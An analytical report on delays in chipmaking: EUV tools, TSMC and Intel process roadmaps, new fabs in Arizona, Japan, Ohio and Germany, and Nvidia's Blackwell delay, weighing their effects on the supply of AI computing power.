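A process can also be late because a machine that every manufacturer needs does not exist yet. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the clearest case. In 2001, a group of American laboratories and chip companies led by Intel showed a prototype and expected manufacturers to use EUV around 2005. Samsung became the first to make chips with EUV in volume in late 2018, about thirteen years later than expected.

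The hardest part was making enough light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and guide the light with mirrors, each of which reflects at most about 70% of it. After ten mirrors, the share left is:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

The source therefore has to be extremely bright. In the design that finally worked, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into glowing plasma.

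In the early 2010s, the light sources for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines produced a few tens of watts at most, and chip manufacturers wanted about 250. With a dim source, each wafer needs a longer exposure, so an expensive machine processes too few wafers to pay for itself. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of EUV machines, did not demonstrate 250 watts until 2017.

No chipmaker could avoid this delay by working harder on its own process or by buying the tool from another supplier. Intel, TSMC and Samsung all invested in ASML in 2012 to speed up the work, and still waited six years or more. A late shared tool delays all chipmakers that need it at once, whereas customers can sometimes turn to a rival when only one manufacturer is late, as they did during Intel's 10-nanometer delay.

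Manufacturers could still choose how much to depend on EUV. TSMC designed the first version of N7 without it and delivered that version on time. It then used EUV for a few layers in a later version in 2019, and more widely in N5. Intel first sold chips made with EUV in 2023, four years after TSMC began volume production with it, so the late arrival of EUV machines explains only part of the delay to Intel 4.

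Chipmakers face the same choice with High-NA EUV, a newer kind of scanner that prints finer lines. According to the roadmap Tom's Hardware describes, TSMC will avoid these machines through 2029, partly because of their cost. 张 reports that chief executive C.C. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC would adopt them in 2030, when he expects them to be mature. Intel plans to use them for 14A, its successor to 18A. This adds a risk to Intel's schedule that TSMC's doesn't have.

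### Promises still open in December 2026

A16 is the most likely of TSMC's current processes to end the company's run of on-time dates. In October 2025, TSMC still expected volume production in the second half of 2026 (TrendForce, 2025), but its April 2026 roadmap moved A16 to 2027 (Semiconductor Engineering, 2026). Kevin Zhang, a TSMC deputy chief operating officer, told reporters that the process would be ready in 2026 but that volume production depended on customers and should start in 2027.

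In August, 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's more optimistic claim that TSMC had finished developing and verifying A16 and would begin volume production in the fourth quarter. On 11 November, Sean (2026), in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*, still described A16 as a target that had produced no revenue. The newspaper may have used "volume production" to mean what Zhang called readiness.

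If Zhang's timetable holds, A16 will arrive later than TSMC first promised, though perhaps only by months. His explanation is plausible. Wei said in October that some AI accelerators may use backside power but phones such as the iPhone do not, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點*. A16 therefore lacks the large phone orders that usually fill a new TSMC process early. But outsiders can't rule out a technical problem. A16 matters more to AI than most processes because TSMC designed it for data center chips.

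**A14** is on schedule so far. TSMC announced it in 2025 for production in 2028, and in October 2026 it still planned risk production for 2027 and volume production for 2028. In July, TSMC reported that a test chip had reached close to 90% of its target device performance and that a 256-megabit memory array had a yield close to 90%. These results are encouraging, though a small, regular memory array is far easier to make than a large accelerator. TSMC also said that customers were completing A14 designs ahead of schedule. The start of risk production, planned for 2027, will be the first real test of the schedule.

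**Intel's 14A** has almost the same timetable, with risk production in the second half of 2027 and volume production in 2028. In autumn 2026, Intel released version 0.9 of the process design kit, the rules and transistor models that customers need to design chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available* says version 1.0, due in the first quarter of 2027, should confirm that the process is ready for high-volume manufacturing.

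Intel says defect density on its 14A process is falling faster than it did on 18A. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* quotes Intel's chief financial officer as saying "we have not seen this performance since 22nm", which was Intel's last process before the delays began. Intel was also pleased with its 10-nanometer pilot line in early 2015, months before it announced another delay, so such remarks deserve limited weight until wafers reach customers.

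Intel's commitment to 14A has become firmer. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might pause or drop the process if it could not find a major outside customer. A year later it said it had committed fully to volume production in 2028, citing progress with outside customers and demand for its own products. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel had still not named a committed customer when Intel released the design kit. In December, Pravda.ru's *Nvidia и Apple присматриваются* called Tesla the first confirmed customer, but this is a weak source for a contract of that size.

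## TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC said in 2020 that its first factory in Arizona would start production in 2024. It later postponed the start to 2025, but then declared volume production in the last quarter of 2024. The second factory will be six to nine months late if TSMC keeps to its latest date. The company's schedule in early 2025 implied a delay of one to two years.

### How a fab is built and started

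A fab needs a large and very steady supply of electricity, highly purified water, industrial gases and a plant to treat its waste. Some builders bring these utilities to the site while others put up the outer building, called the shell. They build the cleanroom inside the shell. This hall will hold the production machines, and fans and filters keep its air almost free of dust.

Before the machines arrive, engineers check that the room's temperature, pressure and humidity are stable. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* (2025) calls this step environmental qualification. Specialists then move in the machines, known as tools, and connect them to power, gases and drains. Most tools take between hours and days each to install and tune, but the scanners that print the patterns take much longer. Getting the first group of tools to work together takes months.

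The next step is process transfer, in which engineers in Arizona reproduce a process that TSMC developed and already has working in Taiwan. Two machines of the same model can behave slightly differently, so the engineers run test wafers, compare the results with those from Taiwan, and adjust each step until the results match. TSMC and its customers then qualify the fab by testing finished chips for performance and reliability. The ramp comes next, with the fab starting more wafers each month as more tools come into use.

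Some of this work can overlap. TSMC can train staff in Taiwan and order tools before the building exists, and it can sell chips made in one part of the cleanroom while installers put tools in another.

Other steps have a fixed order. Tools can't go into a dusty room, and a wafer has to pass through every type of tool, so one missing type delays the first complete wafer. A wafer spends roughly three months in a leading-edge fab, so engineers get only a few full rounds of testing a year, and extra money does little to speed up those rounds.

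A company can also build a fab's shell early and decide later when to install the tools and which process to use, as TSMC did with its second Arizona fab. An empty shell costs far less than a full set of tools and goes out of date more slowly.

### The first fab

In May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced a fab that would make 20,000 wafers a month on its 5-nanometer process. It planned to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024, and to spend about $12 billion through 2029. The company said it was counting on support from the federal government and the state of Arizona.

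Construction began in April 2021. In December 2022, TSMC announced a larger plan, which it summarized in its 2022 annual report. The first fab would use N4, an improved version of the 5-nanometer process, and would still start production in 2024. A second fab, already under construction, would make 3-nanometer chips from 2026. The two fabs together would cost about $40 billion.

In July 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors that the first fab was entering the critical phase of tool installation without enough workers with the specialized skills to do it. TSMC had been aiming to start N4 production in late 2024 (Fortune, 2023), but Liu now expected it "to be pushed out to 2025" (TSMC call transcript, 2023). In January 2024, he narrowed the new date to the first half of 2025 (transcript published by Insider Monkey).

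TSMC beat that date. The company says in its 2024 annual report that the fab entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, "earlier than scheduled", with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. Dolphin Research's summary of the January 2025 earnings call attributes the earlier start to good results from the first engineering wafers.

The fab started production ahead of its revised schedule and met the original target of 2024 with less than three months to spare, so the one-year delay that TSMC had announced did not happen. TSMC still took about three and a half years from the start of construction to production, roughly a year longer than the average that VerWey found for American fabs in the 2010s. It met the original target because the schedule allowed enough time, even though Liu called that schedule "aggressive".

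The start date comes from TSMC itself, and there is some reason to doubt it. According to the Arizona Technology Council (2025), a local business newspaper still expected in December 2024 that mass production would begin in the first quarter of 2025. If the newspaper was right, the slip was up to three months.

The declaration also doesn't show when the fab reached its planned 20,000 wafers a month. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) described the fab as still ramping up in July 2026, though already contributing to profits. We can't measure a slip for full output because TSMC's 2020 announcement set no date for it.

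### The second fab

TSMC's promised dates for the two fabs changed as follows:

| Date of statement | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 2024 | Not yet announced |
| December 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| July 2023 | 2025 | No new date |
| January 2024 | First half of 2025 | 2027 or 2028 |
| January 2025 | Started in the fourth quarter of 2024 | 2028 |
| July 2025 | In production | Several quarters earlier than planned |
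| January 2026 | In production | Second half of 2027 |
| October 2026 | In production | Third quarter of 2027 |

In January 2024, while the second fab's shell was under construction, Liu announced that the fab would be postponed. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that TSMC was also no longer certain to install its 3-nanometer process there.

TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates 2nd Arizona Fab Production; Ramp-Up Schedules for Japan, Germany Undisclosed* (2025) reported that the second factory's building was complete by July 2025. C.C. Wei, by then chairman as well as chief executive, said TSMC was working to bring production there forward by several quarters. In January 2026 he moved the start of production from 2028 to the second half of 2027. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that American customers had urged TSMC to speed up.

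In October 2026, Wei said volume production at the second Arizona factory would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. In January he had said the second half of 2027, so the latest change moves the start up by about three months.

The new date leaves little time to fix problems. Wei said in mid-October that workers were still moving in and installing tools, and Chen had reported that this work would begin in the fourth quarter of 2026. If so, TSMC has at most a year to install the first tools, transfer the process and qualify the fab. At the first fab, workers were already installing tools in July 2023, and production began at least fourteen months later. TSMC now has experienced staff and a working fab next door, so a faster start is plausible. Tom's Hardware expects the first volumes to be limited in any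 case.

### The third fab and beyond

TSMC began building its third Arizona fab in April 2025, for its N2 and A16 processes. It had earlier promised 2-nanometer chips from this fab before the end of the decade, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. It has since said it wants to go faster. Chen reports that tools will start to arrive in September 2027. If production follows about a year later, as TSMC plans for the second fab, it would begin in autumn 2028.

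Focus Taiwan gave a much earlier date, 2026, for the third fab's tools, but in SemiWiki's text of the January 2026 call, Wei gives that date for the second fab's tools. He also said TSMC was applying for permits to build a fourth fab, and by July the company had begun preparing the site.

### Why the dates moved

TSMC blamed the first fab's delay on a shortage of workers who could install its tools. Liu said the company would send experienced technicians from Taiwan for a short period to train local workers. Arizona's construction unions said the state had enough skilled workers and accused TSMC of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper labor from abroad.

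Both accounts may be partly right. Intel has built fabs in Arizona for decades, so many local workers had experience with such projects, which supports the unions' account. But Intel was expanding nearby at the time and needed some of the same workers. Installing the newest tools also takes more specialized skills than constructing the building, and TSMC had never built a leading-edge fab in the United States.

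By January 2024, TSMC had signed an agreement with the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents the unions. Liu said it covered training, site safety, local hiring and regular communication. The training relates to TSMC's complaint, and the local hiring to one of the unions' complaints. The fab then started earlier than TSMC's revised date. Either better-trained workers or better management could explain this, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

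A lack of tool installers can't directly explain the second fab's delay, because in January 2024 that building was still a shell. The first fab's trouble may have indirectly delayed the second, since TSMC would want to use the same experienced people at both sites. An analyst on the January call asked whether the second fab would still follow the first by two years. With the first due in 2025, that gap would have put the second in 2027, so it doesn't explain a postponement to 2028.

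Liu gave two other reasons on that call, according to Insider Monkey's transcript. He said the choice of technology depended partly on "how much incentives" the American government would provide, and that what TSMC installs in its overseas fabs depends on local customer demand at the time.

DatacenterDynamics (2024) noted that TSMC was then negotiating for money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Those talks gave TSMC good reason to sound hesitant. The government finalized a $6.6 billion grant in November 2024. The grant may have made the project more attractive, but two months later TSMC's date for the second fab was still 2028.

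Costs gave TSMC another reason to wait. TSMC's founder had estimated that making chips in the United States cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. When an analyst asked about this in July 2023, Liu said the estimate was right at current labor and supply-chain costs. Liu expected subsidies and tax credits to cover the gap for about the first five years. High costs make an owner less willing to equip a factory before customers need it, though they don't slow construction itself.

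There is less evidence that permits and building codes caused the delays. Liu did not mention them in his prepared remarks when he postponed the first fab, or in his answer about the second. They may have slowed construction in Arizona, but they don't explain why TSMC changed its promised dates when it did.

Customer demand best explains the second fab's changing dates, because it fits both the postponement and the later move to an earlier date. In July 2023, TSMC expected its revenue to fall by about 10% that year, and processors for AI servers brought in only about 6% of sales. Delaying an expensive fab would have cost it little. According to 张, TSMC's revenue in dollars was 41% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Wei said he did not want to leave any business to competitors.

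Political pressure may also have helped speed up the second fab. The week Wei announced the 2027 date, the *New York Times* reported that TSMC would commit to building at least five fabs in Arizona as part of talks on lower American tariffs for Taiwan. But TSMC had already said in July 2025 that it was speeding up the second fab to meet demand, so the talks are unlikely to be the main reason.

### What a forecaster could have got wrong

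TSMC's statement of July 2023 implied that the first fab would be up to a year late, but it was on time. The 2028 date implied that the second fab would be one to two years late, but TSMC now expects a delay of six to nine months. In both cases, a forecast made when the outlook was worst would have overstated the delay. Ignoring the postponements would also have produced a wrong forecast for the second fab, which will miss its original date even if everything goes well.

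TSMC could bring the second fab forward because it had a finished building, a process that already worked in Taiwan and customers who wanted more chips. More demand could not have shortened Intel's 10-nanometer delay, because the problem was low yields. Even when the building is finished, the time needed to install the tools and qualify the fab limits how early it can open. If demand for AI chips fell, TSMC could delay its later fabs again.

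How much a delay affects AI also depends on what is scarce at the time. On the July 2023 call in which Liu postponed the first fab, Wei said TSMC could make enough wafers for AI chips but was short of advanced packaging. The delay in Arizona would therefore have had little effect on AI companies' computing power in the short run. The second fab, a 3-nanometer one, matters more because 3-nanometer capacity is now so tight that TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools in Taiwan to increase it. In July 2026, TSMC was also planning three new 3-nanometer fabs worldwide, including this one, and in October it announced a fourth, in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, as 张 reports. If the second Arizona fab slips again, the delay will probably affect AI companies sooner than a delay to the first would have.

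## Other new chip factories since the CHIPS Act

Chipmakers have announced at least nine other large fabs on new sites since 2021, and only one has opened on time. The longest delays, at Intel's sites in Ohio and Germany, came mainly from a shortage of customers and money, and much less from slow construction.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides about $52 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion mainly for grants to companies that build factories. The government pays out each grant as the company reaches agreed milestones. This rewards companies for staying on schedule, but they have to finance the work themselves until each payment arrives.

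The milestones did not keep Intel on schedule. In February 2025, Intel postponed its first Ohio fab by several years, although NIST, the agency that runs the grant program, lists the fab among the projects in Intel's award. That August, the government exchanged the unpaid part of the award for Intel shares and dropped the project milestones.

Waiting for a grant can delay a project. Intel put off its groundbreaking ceremony in Ohio in June 2022, while Congress was debating the CHIPS Act. Federal money can also trigger a federal environmental review, as CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* warned before the Act passed. Congress exempted many funded projects from this review in 2024, but by then it had already delayed some.

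### Nine fabs and their dates

Most of these dates come from the companies. Each slip is measured from the end of the promised period, and the year in brackets is when the company or a news report last gave the date.

| Fab | First promised production | Actual or latest date | Slip | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Ohio | End of 2025 | 2030 or 2031 (2026) | Four to six years | Too few customers, too little money |
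| Intel, Magdeburg, Germany | 2027 | Cancelled in July 2025 | None to measure | Too few customers, too little money |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Second half of 2024 | 2026 (2024) | One to two years | Late subsidy, then too few customers |
| Micron, Idaho | 2025 | Mid-2027, first wafers (2026) | About 18 months | Weak memory market (inferred) |
| Micron, New York | Second half of the decade | 2030 (2026) | Promise too vague to measure | Environmental review |
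| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | End of 2024 | December 2024 | None | |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, second fab | End of 2027 | 2028 (2026) | Up to a year | Local traffic, then a change of process |
| TSMC and partners, Dresden, Germany | End of 2027 | End of 2027 (2024) | Not yet due | |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2027 | 2027 (2025) | Not yet due | |

The owner's choice to wait is the most common of the five reasons for delay at these factories. It explains the delays at both Intel sites, most of Samsung's delay and probably Micron's in Idaho. Micron never gave a single clear reason for the Idaho delay, but memory prices collapsed soon after it announced the fab in 2022, and it cut spending on new capacity. It has since moved the Idaho date up from the second half of 2027 to mid-2027.

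Permitting is the main cause of delay at only one site, Micron's in New York. Micron planned to start building there in 2024 but broke ground in January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, blamed environmental reviews and local protests for delays to Micron and two other projects. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 report to the president that put the permitting time for larger fabs at 12 to 18 months, so Micron's delay is not extraordinary.

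The second Kumamoto fab is harder to classify because, strictly, TSMC has dropped the fab it promised in 2024 and is building a more advanced one on the same site. TSMC first blamed heavy local traffic for a late start to construction. It then changed the plan from older processes to its 3-nanometer process, and 张 reports that TSMC now expects volume production in 2028.

None of the companies behind these fabs has named a technical failure as the main reason for a delay. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with heavy support from the Japanese government, runs the greatest technical risk because it has never made a chip in volume. It started its pilot line on schedule in April 2025, but much work remains between starting a pilot line and producing chips commercially.

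The table probably makes the industry look slower than it is. Chipmakers add much of their capacity beside existing fabs, where utilities and trained staff are already in place. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction, and most of the factories it plans are in Taiwan. A new 3-nanometer fab in Tainan is on schedule for the first half of 2027.

### Why the longest delays happened

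When Intel (2022) announced the Ohio site, it expected production to start at the end of 2025. TrendForce later gave the end of 2026 as the new date, and ENR, a construction magazine, gave 2027. In September 2024, Pat Gelsinger told employees that nothing had changed in Ohio, in a message Intel published as *Pat Gelsinger on Foundry Momentum, Progress on Plan*. Five months later, Intel postponed production at the first fab to 2030 or 2031 and at the second to 2032. Intel said in its *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025) that the start of production had to match "the needs of our business and broader market demand".

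A company that had failed to build on time might give the same explanation, so it needs checking against typical construction times. Intel broke ground in September 2022. If construction had taken 918 days, VerWey's average for American fabs in the 2010s, production would have started in March 2025, and if it had taken twice that, in September 2027. Even construction that slow would therefore explain less than two years of the delay.

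Intel's spending also fits its explanation. WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) reports that Intel had spent just over $5 billion of a planned $28 billion on the site by the end of 2025. Most of the cost of a fab is equipment, so an owner can postpone most of the spending by finishing the building slowly. Intel needed to save money after losing almost $19 billion in 2024. Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025* (2025) also lists Gelsinger's departure among the causes of the delay.

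On Intel's *INTC Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), his successor, Lip-Bu Tan, called the company's recent investment in capacity "unwise and excessive". He slowed the Ohio project further and cancelled the projects in Germany and Poland. From then on, Intel would add capacity only when customers committed to buying the output.

PC Gamer's *Intel's German megafab dream is over* mentions that the German fab also had problems with European funding and that Neolithic remains were discovered on the site. These slowed the preparations, but Intel said it paused the project in 2024 because it expected weak demand. The German government's subsidy, which The Stack's *New Intel CEO kills off $50 billion in global projects* puts at €10 billion, wasn't enough to save the project.

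The evidence on Samsung is thinner. TrendForce blamed the delay to 2025 on the lack of a CHIPS grant. Samsung reached a preliminary agreement for one in April 2024, but by then the date had slipped to 2026. If the grant had been the only problem, Samsung would probably have sped up once it had the money. Tesla became Taylor's first large announced customer in July 2025, when it signed a $16.5 billion contract for its AI6 chip. This sequence suggests customers mattered more than the subsidy, though it doesn't rule out slow construction as a smaller cause.

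The hypothesis fits Intel well and Samsung moderately well, but a lack of customers often has a technical cause. Both companies had trouble with yields on their newest processes, and neither could fill a new fab until chip designers trusted its process, regardless of the state of the overall market.

### When demand came back

Restarting a paused fab doesn't recover the lost time. By October 2026, Intel could not make enough server processors. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

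According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* (2026), Intel is adding capacity elsewhere by expanding its Irish fab and converting production lines in Oregon. It expects both to help in the second half of 2027. It has also started installing equipment early at Fab 62, its next Arizona fab, which it expects to open by the end of 2028.

Intel installed the first large roof-supporting truss at its Ohio site in October 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *Intel's $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays* gives the same completion dates as before, 2030 and 2031. Much of the building has yet to be built, and TSMC needed at least fourteen months to get from tool installation to production at its first Arizona fab, so the Ohio site would probably not produce chips before 2029 even if Intel resumed construction at full speed.

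The current shortage also doesn't guarantee demand for the Ohio fab. Intel now needs more capacity for its older Intel 3 process, but NIST describes Ohio as a site for 14A and later processes. In November, Tan announced the first outside customer for Intel's advanced processes, but UA.News' *Intel signs first external chip manufacturing contract* reports that the contract is for 18A-P, an improved version of 18A.

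Another company may use the site first. TechSpot's *SK Hynix eyes Intel's Ohio fabs for US memory production* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, might lease space there. On 30 November, HeadTopics' *SK하이닉스, 인텔 팹 지분 인수로 오하이오 D램 생산 가속화* said that SK Hynix had secured the site. But it also called the site "under review" and said that the Korean government would have to approve the use of protected memory technology abroad, so it is too early to count on SK Hynix using the site.

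### How long fabs take to build

VerWey's study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is still the broadest comparison of construction times. Its averages for 635 fabs, from the start of construction to the start of production, differ by region:

| Region | Average, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days |
| South Korea | 620 days |
| Taiwan | 654 days |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days |
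| China | 701 days |
| Americas | 736 days |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days |

TrendForce gives 736 days as the U.S. figure, but it covers all of the Americas. The trend for the United States alone is worse, with the average rising from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22.

Taiwan's average rose from 610 days in the 1990s to 703 in the 2000s, then fell to 642 in the 2010s. China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, when China built 95 fabs. VerWey blames American permitting rules for part of the gap. His figures can't show this directly because the count starts with construction and excludes time spent getting permits before then.

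The averages also count deliberate pauses as construction time. Intel began a fab in Arizona in 2011, left it empty in 2014 and opened it in 2020. One six-year pause in a group of 22 fabs raises the group's average by about 100 days, or 40% of the American increase. If that fab is in the sample, some of the apparent slowdown in construction was due to Intel waiting for demand.

VerWey notes other limits. The data leave out expansions of existing fabs. Foreign companies own most of the advanced fabs in China, so China's speed is weak evidence of how fast Chinese chipmakers build. The regional averages also mix simple fabs with advanced ones. Among fabs that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, those in China averaged 655 days, and the United States had none.

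The study measures how long construction took, not whether the owner met its schedule. Projects in a country where construction is slow can still finish on schedule if companies allow enough time, as TSMC did with its first Arizona fab.

Exyte's newer *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives an average construction time of 19 months for Taiwan, half Exyte's earlier figure for the United States. Exyte has direct knowledge of many projects because it builds fabs, but it also sells services to companies that want to build faster. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* attributes slower American construction to a lack of experienced builders and says the country has had no large-scale fab construction for more than 20 years. That last claim seems too strong, given the 22 new fabs that VerWey counts in the 2010s and Intel's long record in Arizona.

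### Why the first Kumamoto fab was on time

TSMC announced its first Kumamoto fab in late 2021 and promised production by the end of 2024. Construction began in April 2022, crews worked around the clock, and volume production began in December 2024.

That is about 32 months, at least ten months faster than TSMC's first Arizona fab but more than a year slower than VerWey's average for Japan. So the fab was on schedule partly because TSMC had allowed plenty of time.

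Kumamoto's processes were also much easier to transfer than Arizona's. Kumamoto uses older processes, from 28 to 12 nanometers, that TSMC had run in Taiwan for years and that don't require EUV machines. In Arizona, TSMC had to reproduce one of its most advanced processes with a new workforce.

Sony, which makes image sensors next door, and Denso, a car-parts maker, were customers from the start and own shares in the fab. The Japanese government approved the fab's subsidy in June 2022, two months after construction began, whereas the American government did not finalize TSMC's grant until November 2024. Kumamoto already had chip factories, suppliers and trained workers.

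The second Kumamoto fab is late even though it has the same owner and region as the first, so experienced local builders don't guarantee a punctual fab if the owner changes its plans. Dresden will be a useful test of the other causes because, like the first Kumamoto fab, it combines older processes with customers who own shares. If it opens by the end of 2027 despite Europe's slower construction, a simple process and committed buyers probably matter more than location.

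Opening on time also didn't guarantee strong sales. In July 2026, Wei said that demand for older processes was "not that strong" outside a few areas, though TSMC was adding capacity in Kumamoto for image sensors.

### Which of these fabs matter for AI

The first Kumamoto fab and the Dresden fab hardly affect the supply of AI computing power. They make image sensors and chips for cars and industry, while AI accelerators need far more advanced processes.

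Intel's Ohio site, Samsung's Taylor site, the second Kumamoto fab and Rapidus's fab could all make advanced processors. The Kumamoto fab probably matters most for the next few years, because its 3-nanometer process already works, AI companies use it, and it is in short supply. Rapidus and Samsung still have to show that they can make large chips at good yields, and the Ohio site is too late to affect supply this decade.

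Micron's fabs matter because accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM memory chips placed beside the processor. Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, according to HeadTopics. Micron's first Idaho fab could therefore help relieve the shortage from late 2027, and its second is due to make its first wafers at the end of 2028. The New York fab will probably start production too late to help.

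Making more DRAM wafers doesn't by itself increase HBM supply, because the memory maker also has to stack and package the chips. SK Hynix is building a plant for this in Indiana, but it now targets mass production in the second half of 2029, a year later than it first announced. More of the near-term increase in supply may come from South Korea, where the company plans to open its first cleanroom at Yongin in February 2027 and start volume production in the fourth quarter.

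### Terafab

Terafab is a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX, two of Elon Musk's companies, plan to build in Grimes County, Texas. Musk raised the idea at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Floats 'Terafab' as Tesla's Next Big AI Chip Bet* (2025) reported a first target of 100,000 wafers a month and a later target of 1 million. The first target is within the range of estimates for TSMC's entire N2 capacity at the end of 2026.

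The money committed so far would pay for much less. Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab* gives an initial investment of $16.8 billion and says each new TSMC fab in Texas would cost at least $20 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says building his own 'TeraFab' chip fab* estimates that a leading-edge fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month costs tens of billions of dollars. At $20 billion each, five such fabs would cost $100 billion, not far below the $119 billion that Mint gives as the possible total for all phases. There is no visible funding for tenfold growth beyond that.

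Tesla and SpaceX also need a manufacturing process. They have planned to use Intel's 14A, which Intel does not expect to produce in volume until 2028. In October 2026, Musk confirmed that he was also talking to TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* noted that TSMC would probably bring its own process, which might displace Intel's.

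The main obstacle to a deal is disagreement over who would run the factory. Musk wants Terafab to run it and lease part of the cleanroom to TSMC, but Wei told investors on 15 October that "the fab has to be run by TSMC", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. Wei said the two sides had reached no conclusion, and that TSMC had separately sent teams to look at sites in Texas.

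TSMC's involvement would make Terafab more credible, since Musk's companies have never manufactured advanced chips. Unlike Intel in Ohio, they have a large buyer for the output from the first day, but that doesn't shorten construction or fix a poor yield. If construction started in early 2027 and Terafab took the three to five years that Wei gave for TSMC's fabs, it would reach high output between 2030 and 2032.

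## Late and cancelled AI accelerators

A fault in Blackwell, Nvidia's accelerator for 2024, delayed the chip by about three months. The racks, cabinets that wire 72 of the chips into one computer, also had problems and were three to five months late. Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, began shipping on time in August 2026. Newer competitors have a worse record, and Intel and Tesla have together cancelled at least three designs since 2023. Most buyers could get other chips instead, so the world lost much less compute than one would expect from these delays.

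### From design to delivery

Before manufacturing, engineers simulate an accelerator's circuits and can usually correct a fault in days or weeks. They then send the finished design to the fab, a step called tape-out. The fab has masks made from the design, and a set costs tens of millions of dollars on an advanced process.

The first chips, called first silicon, come back a few months later. If they have a fault, the engineers change some of the masks and order a new version, known as a stepping. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'* estimates that each stepping takes about three months, including the time to find the fault.

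A stepping takes less time if only the wiring is wrong. The fab makes the transistors first and adds the wiring on top, so it can set aside half-finished wafers and complete them with the corrected masks. If the transistors are faulty, the fab has to start again from bare silicon. Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor reportedly had 500 bugs and needed about a dozen steppings, five of them from bare silicon.

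The next step is advanced packaging, where a fault can take months to correct because the fix may require new masks for the chip itself. A failed package usually also wastes the working dies and memory inside it.

Server makers then mount the packages on boards and install the boards in racks. They can fix a leaking pipe or a bad cable without making new chips, but redesigning, ordering and testing parts for thousands of racks can still take months.

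Software faults are the easiest to correct because engineers can update machines already in use, but poor software can still reduce sales of a finished chip. Intel released its Gaudi 3 accelerator in 2024 as promised, then missed its $500 million sales target for the year, partly because customers found the software hard to use.

The later a fault is found, the more chips are already in production. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) reports that Nvidia and TSMC were aiming for more than a million Blackwell chips a quarter. If each chip took four months from bare wafer to finished package, a packaging fault found once production reached that rate would affect more than 1.3 million chips, compared with a few wafers if it were found in first silicon. The correction takes about as long in both cases, but finding the fault late also means scrapped chips, idle suppliers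 and customers with empty buildings.

### The fault in the Blackwell chip

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024. In May, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter, ramp up in the third and reach customers in the fourth, according to Quartz. If he meant quarters of Nvidia's financial year, the ramp-up was due between August and October 2024.

In early August, Nvidia told Microsoft, Meta, Google and other customers to expect a delay of at least three months. SiliconANGLE's *Design flaw discovery set to delay launch of Nvidia's new Blackwell GPUs* (2024) relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that a manufacturing partner had found a design flaw "unusually late" in production.

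Nvidia confirmed part of this story on 28 August. It said it had changed a Blackwell mask to improve yield and would begin ramping up production in the fourth quarter of its financial year (November to January). The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* (2024) also noted a $908 million write-down, mainly for failed Blackwell parts.

Huang later said that the chip's design had worked but too few of the chips made were usable, and that Nvidia was to blame. He added that a Blackwell computer needed seven new chips, all entering production at the same time (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee (2024), in *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*).

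Nvidia did not describe the fault, but Patel and colleagues traced it to the packaging. Earlier accelerators sat on a single thin slab of silicon that carried signals between processor and memory. Silicon is brittle, so these slabs can't be made much larger. Blackwell has two large dies and was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, a version of TSMC's packaging that replaces the slab with an organic layer containing small silicon bridges.

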